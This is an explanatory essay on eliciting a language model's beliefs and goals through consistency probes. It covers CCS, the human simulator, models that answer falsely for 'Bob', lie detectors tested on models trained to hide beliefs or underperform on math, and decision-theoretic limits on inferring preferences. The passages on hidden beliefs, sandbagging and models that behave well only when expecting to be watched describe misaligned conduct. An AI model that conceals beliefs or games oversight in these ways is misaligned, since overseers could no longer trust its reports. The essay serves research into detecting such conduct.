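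Canavan and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for AIs breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could collect a labelled test set for that, because the violations are by definition ones that people miss. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use, but warn that a method could pass all of their own tests and still fail on a problem nobody thought of. Africa and Mani advise developers to check a model for bad behavior after consistency training as well as before.

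Canavan and colleagues left out several approaches that might do better. They did not test any method that fine-tunes the model, although Wen and colleagues got most of ICM's best results that way. They also did not test consistency rules more sophisticated than those behind CCS and bootstrapping, or rebalancing, in which a rough classifier first guesses the labels so that the training set can include more examples of the rare kind. Rebalancing may only move the problem to the rough classifier, which could itself learn a salient feature. The study also did not test models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

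## Whether stronger logical constraints can isolate the model's own beliefs

The CCS loss compares each statement only with its own negation, so any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy it. Logic has many more rules, such as that if "A and B" is true, then A is true, and that if A and "if A then B" are both true, then B is true. Burns suspected in 2022 that adding more unsupervised rules could steer a probe toward what a model itself believes and away from other truth-like features, such as what a person would say.

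### What a rule for "and" excludes

The statements "Bats are blind" (false), "Whales are mammals" (true) and "Bats are blind and whales are mammals" can be labeled true or false in eight combinations. The negation rule allows all eight. The rule for "and" allows four, because the combined statement must be true exactly when both of its parts are.

| Bats are blind | Whales are mammals | Both | Allowed? | What could produce these answers |
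|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | yes | the truth |
| True | True | True | yes | a person who believes the myth about bats |
| True | False | False | yes | a person who believes the myth and thinks whales are fish |
| False | False | False | yes | a person who knows bats can see but thinks whales are fish |
| True | False | True | no | a feature for mentioning bats |
| False | True | True | no | a feature for mentioning whales |
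| False | False | True | no | a feature for containing the word "and" |
| True | True | False | no | a feature for making a single claim |

The extra rule is useful because it excludes some surface features. A text about bats still mentions bats after someone adds a clause about whales, so a feature for mentioning bats rates the combined statement true when it should be false. Other surface features still pass on such a small set. All three statements mention animals, for instance, so a feature for mentioning animals gives the second row of the table. A more varied set would exclude that feature too. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* accepts that methods with more rules could avoid its crudest distractors, such as "Banana" and "Shed". The rule for "and" is also the one Burns and colleagues suggested for the sign problem of CCS.

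Adding more compound statements doesn't reduce the four consistent labellings any further, because whether "A or B" and "if A then B" are true depends only on whether A and B are. With both added, there are five statements and 32 possible labellings, of which four are still consistent. Ten unrelated claims, plus the 45 "and" statements that join each pair, have about 36 quadrillion possible labellings. Of these, 1,024 are consistent, the same number that the negation rule leaves for ten questions on their own. Some rules connect the claims themselves, for example that whales can't be both mammals and fish. But a person who thinks whales are fish follows that rule too, by denying that they are mammals.

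The rules of probability extend this to degrees of confidence:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If A has a probability of 0.7 and B has 0.6, "A and B" must have a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. Only one-sixth of possible sets of three probabilities satisfy constraints of this kind. The four logically allowed true/false labellings are the extreme cases, and every other allowed set is a weighted average of them. These constraints would let a probe express doubt, which CCS's confidence loss penalizes, but they can't exclude the beliefs of a mistaken person whose probabilities are consistent with each other.

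### Whether truth looks the same in compound statements

As with the sign problem, a rule for "and" is useful only if the model represents truth in much the same way in compound and simple statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training probes on labelled affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, then testing each probe on the same facts with a "not" added.

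Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes failed on negated statements and attributed this to the probing techniques. Bao and colleagues argue that the failure depends more on the language model. Their probes failed on all six topics with both the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They succeeded on four topics with the larger Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B, on five with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six with its instruction-trained version. The four kinds of probe they tried performed about equally well in the stronger models.

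Success only required an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level. But the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves. On Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, they scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a dataset where probes on the trained model scored 1. In the trained model, probes trained on simple statements also did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder on three topics.

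Logical rules may therefore become easier to apply as models improve. But Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture the overlap between common belief and truth. More capable models may also represent other people's beliefs more consistently, which would make those beliefs harder to exclude.

### Coherent beliefs that belong to someone else

A language model can predict text better if it represents beliefs that are not its own. For example, it can better predict the next sentence of a flat-Earth pamphlet if it tracks what the writer thinks about the horizon, photographs from space and the people who took them. Those beliefs are false, but they can satisfy every logical rule for "not", "and" and "if".

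Robert Huben argued in December 2022, soon after Burns and colleagues released CCS, that language models are good at role-play, so CCS might find the views of someone the model can simulate. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues extended this objection to methods not yet built. They expect features for a simulated agent's beliefs to naturally satisfy the consistency properties of knowledge, so adding new properties wouldn't separate those features from the model's own knowledge. They describe this as speculation, and their experiments with Alice are only partial evidence for it. Levinstein and Herrmann, who also doubt that consistency is enough, found in 2023 that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. Huben's objection also applies to preferences, since a simulated character's preferences can be consistent too.

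A strict enough set of logical rules might favor the model's own beliefs if they were more coherent than those of the people it simulates. People are often inconsistent. For example, they may rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, which is logically impossible. But a model can also simulate a careful writer who makes no such mistakes, and nothing guarantees that its own beliefs are coherent. Any difference in coherence might also be small compared with differences in how prominent the features are.

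### The human simulator

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described an especially difficult competitor to truth in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to ARC, the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might predict the theft while the people saw nothing wrong. Suppose they train a "reporter" to read the AI's internal state and answer questions about it, using cases where they know the right answer. The reporter could get every training question right by translating what the AI has worked out, or by predicting what a person watching the camera would conclude. The second kind of reporter is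 a human simulator. The two give different answers only when the camera is misleading, and people can't provide correct labels for those cases.

Logical rules also fail to exclude a human simulator. It would say that the diamond is in the vault, that the camera works, and that both are true, which is consistent. Labels on easy questions would exclude a flat-earther, and the rule for "and" would exclude a feature that tracks the word "diamond". But a human simulator passes both tests because it agrees with people by design and can be as consistent as they are.

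### Listing the candidates and choosing one

Burns anticipated this problem in December 2022, arguing that a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features. For a typical question, it might be useful for the model to represent whether a statement is true and whether a person would say it is true, but not whether Bill Gates would say so. Researchers could find one feature that satisfies the consistency rules, then look for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. Choosing among K candidates takes log₂ K bits of information. Burns expected to need one to three bits (two to eight candidates) and thought that even ten (1,024 candidates) wouldn't be very different.

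He also suggested a way to get one bit of information without labels. On questions that only a superhuman model can answer, a feature for what people would say should give about 0.5, because people don't know the answers, whereas a feature for the model's own beliefs should give a value close to 0 or 1.

Huben expected hundreds of candidates, such as a superhuman version of each political ideology. These candidates would disagree in complicated ways, and the majority could be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues also think a short list is unlikely. They argue that features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures, believers in various superstitions and famous people would all be useful for predicting internet text.

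The length of the list may matter less than either side suggests, because only questions on which the candidates disagree help to distinguish them. If the model and human experts give the same answers to 1,000 easy questions, the labels for those questions can't show which candidate is the model. Only questions that the experts get wrong or can't answer could show that.

Burns's confidence test needs no labels, but it assumes that people recognize the limits of their knowledge. Someone who believes the myth about bats is usually sure of it, and a conspiracy theorist can be certain about questions that experts leave open. Choosing the most confident candidate could therefore select a character like one of these.

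The search could also miss the right candidate. If two sets of beliefs each imply "yes" for half the questions and agree on 90% of all questions, the correlation between their answers is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so a search for uncorrelated features would find one and skip the other. The 2023 post that trained 20 CCS probes in sequence doesn't test this, because it required perpendicular weights instead of uncorrelated answers.

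### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Testing these arguments requires a model that gives false answers in a known situation while still representing the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 datasets. When the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, a quirky model answers correctly. When the name is "Bob", it makes a systematic mistake, such as accepting a sum whose first digit is one too high or treating the largest city in a region as its capital.

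The hardest test trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, in prompts that named Alice, and tested them on the hardest quarter, in prompts that named Bob. Mallen and colleagues measured the share of the performance gap that each probe recovered:

gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor was 0.53, the average AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling was 0.87, for a probe trained with the right answers in Alice's prompts.

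| Probe | Training data | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Difference between the averages of true and false, on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 72% |
| Logistic regression on single texts | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
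| CCS | all questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% |
| PCA | all questions, Alice's and Bob's | 36% |

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on questions the model was answering as Bob would. This supports the idea behind Burns's proposal, that a model can represent the truth separately from what a character would say. Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's output.

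When trained on all the questions, as its inventors intended, CCS did much worse, with an AUROC of only about 0.58. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA get no direct benefit from needing no labels. They also used labels to decide which direction meant "true". They were encouraged that CCS and PCA rarely learned features that changed with the character, so a probe that did well on Alice's questions could usually be relied on for Bob's too.

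CCS's results also depended on the wording of the prompts. With Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when there was only one phrasing, but none of it when there were at least ten. Ending every prompt with the same question, whether the statement is factually correct, raised the recovery from zero to 52%.

Bob is a much easier case than a simulated expert or a flat-earther, because his mistakes follow one rule on one narrow task and his beliefs on different subjects don't have to fit together. The experiment therefore shows that the truth can be recovered from a model that gives a false answer, but it doesn't test whether logical constraints can be used to choose between two complete sets of beliefs.

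Mallen and colleagues also had success with a detector that learned the typical pattern of probe scores on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual patterns, without trying to find the truth. With the best probes, it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Such a warning could be useful even if nobody knew which of the model's representations was its own belief.

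### Models playing characters with false beliefs

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used characters with more developed views. They instructed three chat models to play 15 of them, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each question, they also collected the answer the same model gave as an ordinary assistant. The dataset has 8,916 answers, which people reviewed.

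True answers in this data come with the assistant's instructions and false ones with the character's, so a probe could score well by recognizing the instructions. The researchers therefore also put both true and false answers after the same character's instructions. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, especially in this version.

Results on three more datasets suggested why. In one, the instructions say that a character named Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13 but don't require her to say so, which tests whether a probe follows her belief instead of the truth. In the others, the false answer is either the more likely continuation or the only one that follows a formatting instruction. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts that included examples where the answer conflicted with an instruction, passed all three.

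That probe succeeded without any rule about "and" or "if", using labelled examples chosen to separate truth from the features that usually accompany it. Its success is evidence that a probe can use activations to distinguish a character's beliefs from the assistant's, which is encouraging for elicitation in general. But von Klinski and colleagues define the model's default belief as whatever the assistant says consistently when it has no reason to lie, and they discard questions that the assistant gets wrong. Their data therefore can't show what a probe would do when the model knows something that people don't, which is the case where a human simulator would fail.

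### Models with verified hidden beliefs

To study how a model conceals its beliefs, researchers need evidence that it has them. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might only have learned to produce the words. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Earlier results on detecting lies in these models are therefore hard to interpret.

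Cooney and colleagues built 13 new models with hidden beliefs from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. One kind believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine word forms. The researchers kept only answers for which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. In tests on new situations, the gender models built from the older Qwen model used the belief in 60% of cases, and those built from the newer one used it in 78%. Models trained to underperform on math in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new math questions.

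The table compares three detectors on models prompted to lie and on the new model organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, and 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
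| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The AUROC values show that the probes still had some information about the lies, but the cutoffs that worked on ordinary text no longer suited them. The causes of the decline differed between probes. On models prompted to keep the same secret as the gender models, the Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the gender models' training probably made lies harder for it to detect. The other two probes did poorly even on the prompted models.

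The experiment shows that a signal that tracks a model's beliefs in one setting can weaken when training instills the lie. A consistency method that relied on the same signal could have the same problem, though the experiment doesn't directly test stronger consistency constraints because none of these detectors uses a logical rule.

A fourth detector, a separate model that reads the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the test cases included only hidden beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues call the problem circular. Showing that a model has a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from beliefs that some method can already detect. A consistency method might recover private beliefs that a model never wrote down, but researchers would need other evidence to confirm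 that it had found the right ones.

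## What consistency can and cannot determine about goals

Many sets of beliefs are logically coherent, but only one of them is entirely true. Many sets of preferences are also coherent, but facts about the world can't distinguish between them, because wanting something isn't a mistake in the way that believing bats are blind is. A small example shows how little information a method would have if it required only that preferences be consistent.

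### Ranking four outcomes

The simplest way to adapt CCS to goals is to replace statements with pairs of outcomes. A prompt asks the model which outcome it prefers, and a probe turns the activations into p(X, Y), the probability that the model prefers X to Y. Negation becomes antisymmetry, the rule that if X is better than Y, then Y is not better than X. Transitivity adds that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. As losses, the two rules could look like this:

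antisymmetry loss = [p(X, Y) + p(Y, X) − 1]²

transitivity loss = p(X, Y) · p(Y, Z) · p(Z, X) + p(Y, X) · p(Z, Y) · p(X, Z)

The antisymmetry loss is the CCS consistency loss applied to new inputs. The transitivity loss is 1 for a confident cycle (X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X) and 0 for any confident ranking. Like CCS, the method would need a confidence loss.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a late request for a refund with one of four replies:

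| Reply | Characters | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| A: "We don't give refunds after thirty days." | 40 | none |
| B: "Sorry, only a tenth." | 20 | 10% |
| C: "Take half and go away." | 22 | 50% |
| D: "Gladly, all of it." | 18 | 100% |

Four outcomes make six pairs. If the prompt presents each pair in both orders, there are 12 yes-or-no questions and 4,096 ways to answer them. Antisymmetry leaves 64 of these. Transitivity rules out the 40 that contain a cycle, leaving 24, one for each possible ranking of the outcomes. All 24 have a loss of zero, so the rules give no reason to choose one over another, just as the rule for "and" left four of eight labellings with no way to tell which was true.

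Here are four of the 24:

| Ranking, best first | What could produce it |
|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | a feature for longer replies |
| D, B, A, C | a feature for more polite replies |
| D, C, B, A | a feature for what the customer would like |
| A, B, C, D | a goal of keeping the company's money |

If the model wants to keep the company's money, the last row is the right answer and the row above it is the exact reverse. CCS has the same sign problem, but the consequences are worse here because a probe with the wrong sign would make a model that works against customers look devoted to them.

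Answers that rank outcomes by any numerical property pass the test, because numerical order can't be circular. Conversely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a preference ordering over a finite set of options can be represented by numbers exactly when it is complete (it compares every pair) and transitive. The test therefore detects whether the answers follow some scale, but not whether that scale measures length or what the model wants.

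Adding outcomes makes the test harder to pass by luck. Ten outcomes make 45 comparisons, and only about one in 9.7 million antisymmetric sets of answers is also transitive. But 3,628,800 rankings still pass. Choosing the right one takes about 22 bits of information that the test doesn't provide, compared with fewer than five for four outcomes.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to measure this with lotteries, which are gambles with known chances. They imposed four axioms on an agent's preferences:

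- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that gives B with probability p, and otherwise C, is at least as good as one that gives A with probability p, and otherwise C.

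Their theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, a number for each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU(lottery) = Σ (probability of outcome k) × u(outcome k)

The Stanford entry uses holidays as an example. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and Bangkok seems as good to you as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets a utility of 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. You could also give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, but then Bangkok must get 4. The zero point and scale of the utilities are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures, but your preferences determine everything else.

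The goal version of CCS could apply the axioms by asking about lotteries as well as certain outcomes. That would exclude candidates that rank certain outcomes sensibly but lotteries erratically. It would not exclude a feature that favors longer replies, because ranking every lottery by its expected length satisfies all four axioms. For example, a coin flip between replies A and D has an expected length of 29 characters, so this feature would rank it above C, which has 22. Ranking by expected politeness or by the customer's expected satisfaction also satisfies the axioms.

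Lotteries don't solve the sign problem either. The rule for "and" can set the sign for beliefs because it treats true and false differently, but the axioms for preferences over lotteries treat good and bad the same way. If every preference is reversed, all the axioms still hold. For example, a coin flip between the best and worst outcomes still ranks between them.

The theorem also starts from preferences that somebody already has. It turns a probe's answers about length into a utility function for length, unique up to scale and zero point, and it turns what a simulated customer would choose into the customer's utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related puzzle about people, who can have consistent preferences in many ways, surely not all of which serve their true ends.

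### Separating what an agent wants from what it expects

Real choices rarely come with stated probabilities, so they depend on what an agent expects as well as what it wants. A model that leaves its monitoring software alone may have no wish to disable it, or it may expect to get caught.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that preferences satisfying certain axioms can reveal both an agent's probabilities and its utilities. The options in his theory are acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The agent's preferences over all such acts determine a single probability function for the states and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point.

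This result depends on an axiom called State Neutrality, under which knowing the state of the world doesn't change how the agent ranks the outcomes. The usual reading goes further and treats each outcome as equally valuable in every state. If its value can vary from state to state, beliefs and desires can trade off against each other. Suppose an agent is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if it stays dry:

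| | Probability of rain | Value of prize in rain | Value of prize if dry | Expected value, bet on rain | Expected value, bet on dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Account 2 | 0.8 | 6.25 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

The two accounts predict the same choices, and would do so for any other prize whose utilities were adjusted in the same way, because multiplying a state's probability by some number and dividing all the utilities in that state by the same number leaves each product of probability and utility unchanged. The same choices therefore fit both an agent who expects rain and an agent who has no idea whether it will rain.

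Savage's theorem picks the first account because that account gives the prize the same value in both states. But someone has to decide which outcomes have a constant value. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that there are often several reasonable choices, each of which can lead to a different "unique" probability and utility.

Lemonade is better on hot days, so its value depends on the weather. Describing the outcome in more detail, as "lemonade in hot weather", helps keep its value fixed. But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including an act that produces lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. It's unclear what a model's answer to a question about that act would mean.

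The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that avoids such impossible acts. It treats acts, outcomes and states alike as propositions, and the desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways in which it could be true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

The mathematician Ethan Bolker found axioms under which preferences fit this formula, but his axioms determine less than Savage's do. The table uses made-up numbers to show two accounts of one agent who is waiting for news.

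| Possible news | Probability, account 1 | Desirability, account 1 | Probability, account 2 | Desirability, account 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.30 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Neutral | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1.2 |

Both accounts rank good news above neutral news and neutral above bad, and they rank every combination the same way. For example, "good or bad" has a desirability of 0 in both, the same as neutral news, so the agent is indifferent between them. "Good or neutral" has a desirability of 0.5 in one and 0.4 in the other, but it ranks second from the top in both. Yet bad news is more likely than good in account 1 and less likely in account 2. The same ranking therefore fits both a pessimist who doesn't mind bad news much and an optimist who dreads it.

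Bolker's theorem requires an infinite set of propositions. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a result that two probability functions on such a set must be identical if they order all the propositions in the same way. Two different probability functions that fit the same preferences must therefore rank some propositions differently by likelihood, not just assign them different numbers.

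Extra conditions can restore uniqueness. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions two: a utility function without upper or lower limits, and a separate ordering of which propositions the agent considers more probable. A successful method for eliciting beliefs could supply that ordering. Researchers could then infer a model's goals from its choices, but any mistake about its beliefs would carry over into the inferred goals.

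### Any behavior maximizes something

The money pump is one argument for expecting advanced AI systems to have coherent preferences. Suppose an agent would trade A for B and B for C, then pay a dollar to trade C for A. It would end up with what it started with, minus a dollar, and someone could repeat this until its money ran out. A capable agent would presumably notice and stop. On this view, powerful systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility.

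Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the Google paper on the limits of CCS, objects that this conclusion rules out nothing. Take any agent at all, and let a history be everything that has happened to it so far. Then define a utility function on histories and actions:

U(history, action) = 1 if the agent would take this action after this history, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a utility function U gives the agent 1 at each step for the action it actually takes and 0 for any other action. Any other behavior would earn less, so the agent maximizes U perfectly. (If a different action could make the run last longer, U must also stay at 0 after the first deviation, or the agent might gain by deviating once and collecting more points later.) In the same way, a robot that twitches according to a random number generator maximizes a function that rewards exactly those twitches, but few people would say it has a goal.

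By the same reasoning, a money pump need not show that an agent is inconsistent. An agent that pays to trade from A to B to C and back to A is inconsistent if having A before and after the trades counts as the same outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, the agent may simply prefer the history that includes the trades.

In elicitation, consistency rules therefore exclude candidates only after somebody has decided which outcomes count as the same. In the refund example, 40 of the 64 answer patterns failed because each reply, such as B, counted as the same outcome in every comparison. If "B when A was available" and "B when C was available" are different outcomes, and likewise for the other replies, then no outcome appears in two comparisons, no cycle can form, and all 64 patterns pass.

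Defenders of the coherence argument reply that utility should depend on the state of the world and not on how it came about, which would make circular trades a real inconsistency. But many ordinary goals do depend on how a state came about. A person who wants to keep a promise cares about what they said last week, and wouldn't be satisfied by a world in which everyone wrongly remembered the promise as kept. States also never repeat exactly, because the agent is at least slightly older each time, so the restriction works only if states are described coarsely.

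A more careful version allows utility functions over histories but merges histories that differ only in ways nobody would care about. Two random sequences of twitches then count as one outcome, so no utility function can reward one but not the other. This seems close to what people mean by a goal. But the merging relies on human judgment about which differences matter, and an AI system with goals strange enough to worry about might care about differences that people ignore.

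Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that restricting utility functions by simplicity instead doesn't work, at least when simplicity means the length of the shortest program, even though a function that lists a robot's every twitch looks very long. They studied how to infer a person's reward function, which is much like a utility function, from behavior, and described an agent as a reward function plus a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into behavior. One of their degenerate examples pairs a reward of 1 for doing whatever the agent does anyway with a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward. A short program can produce that reward function by working out the agent's behavior from its real goal and planner, then rewarding agreement with it, so the degenerate account is never much longer than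 the real one.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives Shah a different reply. She reconstructs the argument he attacks and defends a weaker conclusion, that coherence pushes agents toward consistently making certain outcomes more likely, without guaranteeing that they will do so. This push might come from an agent revising itself to remove inconsistencies, or from the process that builds agents favoring consistent ones. For example, training that grades a model on results would penalize it for repeatedly undoing its own progress.

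Shah's argument is compatible with this. He agrees that people will probably build goal-directed systems, but argues that this conclusion requires premises beyond the theorem. Grace's argument, if it's right, supports the assumption that a capable model's goals would pass a consistency test. But the same pressure would apply to goals of every kind, so the argument doesn't help identify which ones the model has.

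### How goals differ from beliefs

Two chess players can agree completely about where the pieces are and which moves are legal, yet want opposite results without either being confused. Learning more would bring their beliefs closer together, but it wouldn't make them want the same winner.

The same is true of accurate language models and most of the characters they simulate, so a method that picks the wrong character will still get many factual questions right. But two coherent characters could rank the four refund replies in opposite orders, so a method that picks the wrong character may get the goals completely wrong.

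Researchers can also look up the answers to easy factual questions, such as whether whales are mammals, and use them to set a probe's sign or to train an easy-to-hard probe. They can't look up what a model wants. The nearest equivalent is a choice that any sensible agent would make, such as preferring working software to broken software. But a model that wants to help its user and one that wants only to seem helpful would both make that choice. Money and information are also useful for most goals, so finding that a model prefers having more of them reveals very little about what it would use them for.

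The right answers themselves may fail the test, which can't happen with facts. The truth about whales and bats satisfies every rule of logic, so a method can safely reject any set of beliefs that breaks one. Actual preferences can break the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with a pair of choices like these, in which one of 100 numbered tickets determines the prize:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
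|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1 because its prize is certain, and lottery 3 to lottery 4 because both are risky and 3 has the bigger prize. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 34 · u($2,400) is greater than 33 · u($2,500), and the second implies that it is smaller, so no utility function fits both choices. A method that enforced Independence would have to misreport one of them, making these people's preferences look more consistent than they are.

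Requiring preferences to be complete can cause a similar distortion. A person may have no view on whether it's better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty, and many philosophers think rationality doesn't require one. A probe with a confidence loss would still have to produce an answer. That answer counts as a preference if preferences are just choices, as some economists hold, but if a preference is a judgment behind the choice, the answer may not reflect any preference at all.

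A cycle in a model's answers could come from several coherent goals. Suppose a model simulates three characters, who rank three outcomes from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, but two of the three characters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the model's answers follow the majority on each pair, they form a cycle, and a transitivity rule would have to replace them with a ranking that contradicts at least one majority preference.

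### What consistency can contribute

Consistency can still exclude candidates, including some common ones in the case of comparisons. A model that always favors whichever option comes first gives p(X, Y) = 1 and p(Y, X) = 1, for an antisymmetry loss of 1. Random answers about ten outcomes almost never form a ranking. A model that judges one pair by politeness, another by the refund and another by length can also fail, because in the refund example it could prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Passing the test is therefore evidence that the answers follow a fairly stable scale, which a researcher would want to know before asking what the scale measures.

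Consistency also lets us infer more from other evidence. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over D, transitivity implies the other three preferences. With ten outcomes, nine choices between neighbors in the ranking settle all 45 comparisons, although someone who doesn't know the order in advance may need at least 22. The Von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms extend this to gambles that nobody has tested. Consistency can't rank an outcome that doesn't appear in any observed choice.

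An assumption about salience further reduces the evidence needed. Suppose the only scales prominent in the chatbot's activations are the four in the table of rankings. If it sends reply A when it could have sent D, and B when it could have sent C, then only the goal of keeping the company's money fits. Without the assumption, six of the 24 rankings fit those two choices. CCS also relies on an assumption about salience to reduce the evidence needed to identify beliefs.

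The assumption looks riskier for goals. Representing what readers approve of helps a base model predict text, but it is much less obvious why the model would represent a goal of its own. In the tests by Canavan and colleagues, a professor's opinion was enough to displace the truth about math problems. In questions about preferences, a scale for what the reader would like might be at least as prominent, and it would also be consistent.

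Inferring goals from actions also requires an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner. The chatbot that sends A instead of D might want to save money and be good at it, or it might want to please customers and be so bad at it that it always does the opposite. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged, and the reversed account is about as simple as the original. The chatbot might also want nothing and send A out of habit, which corresponds to a reward of zero and a planner that ignores rewards.

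They also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an assistant could do without knowing the right reward function. Whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

They address this by adding what they call normative assumptions, about what counts as roughly rational behavior or which rewards are likely. They argue that people must already share some of these, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. For a language model, the natural assumption is that a system that reliably books the right flights and fixes the right bugs isn't systematically doing the opposite of what it intends. That seems reasonable for a capable model on easy tasks, and it rules out the reversed account, but not a model that imitates a helpful agent out of habit or one that behaves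 well because it expects to be watched.

Researchers studying a language model can read and change its activations, whereas the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs sees only behavior. If a probe found a consistent scale for how much money the company keeps, an experimenter could raise or lower that feature and see whether the chatbot's replies changed accordingly. A scale for length or politeness could pass the consistency test without having any such effect. But even if the replies did change, the chatbot could be saving the company money only as a means to another goal, such as earning a high rating.

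## Attempts to read preferences from language models

Large language models give fairly consistent answers when made to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected such choices from 23 models, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, concluded that value systems have emerged in these models. Later studies found similar consistency in the same kind of test but less in harder tests, and they disagreed about what the consistency means.

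### A utility function fitted to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes in each prompt, asked the model "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually ran each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes and counted how often the model picked each outcome.

Because the answers varied between runs, the researchers fitted a model that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Every comparison draws a fresh utility for both outcomes, and the higher draw wins:

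P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0.5 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick x in Φ(0.5), or 69%, of runs. The better the fitted numbers predict choices left out of the fitting, the more coherent the preferences.

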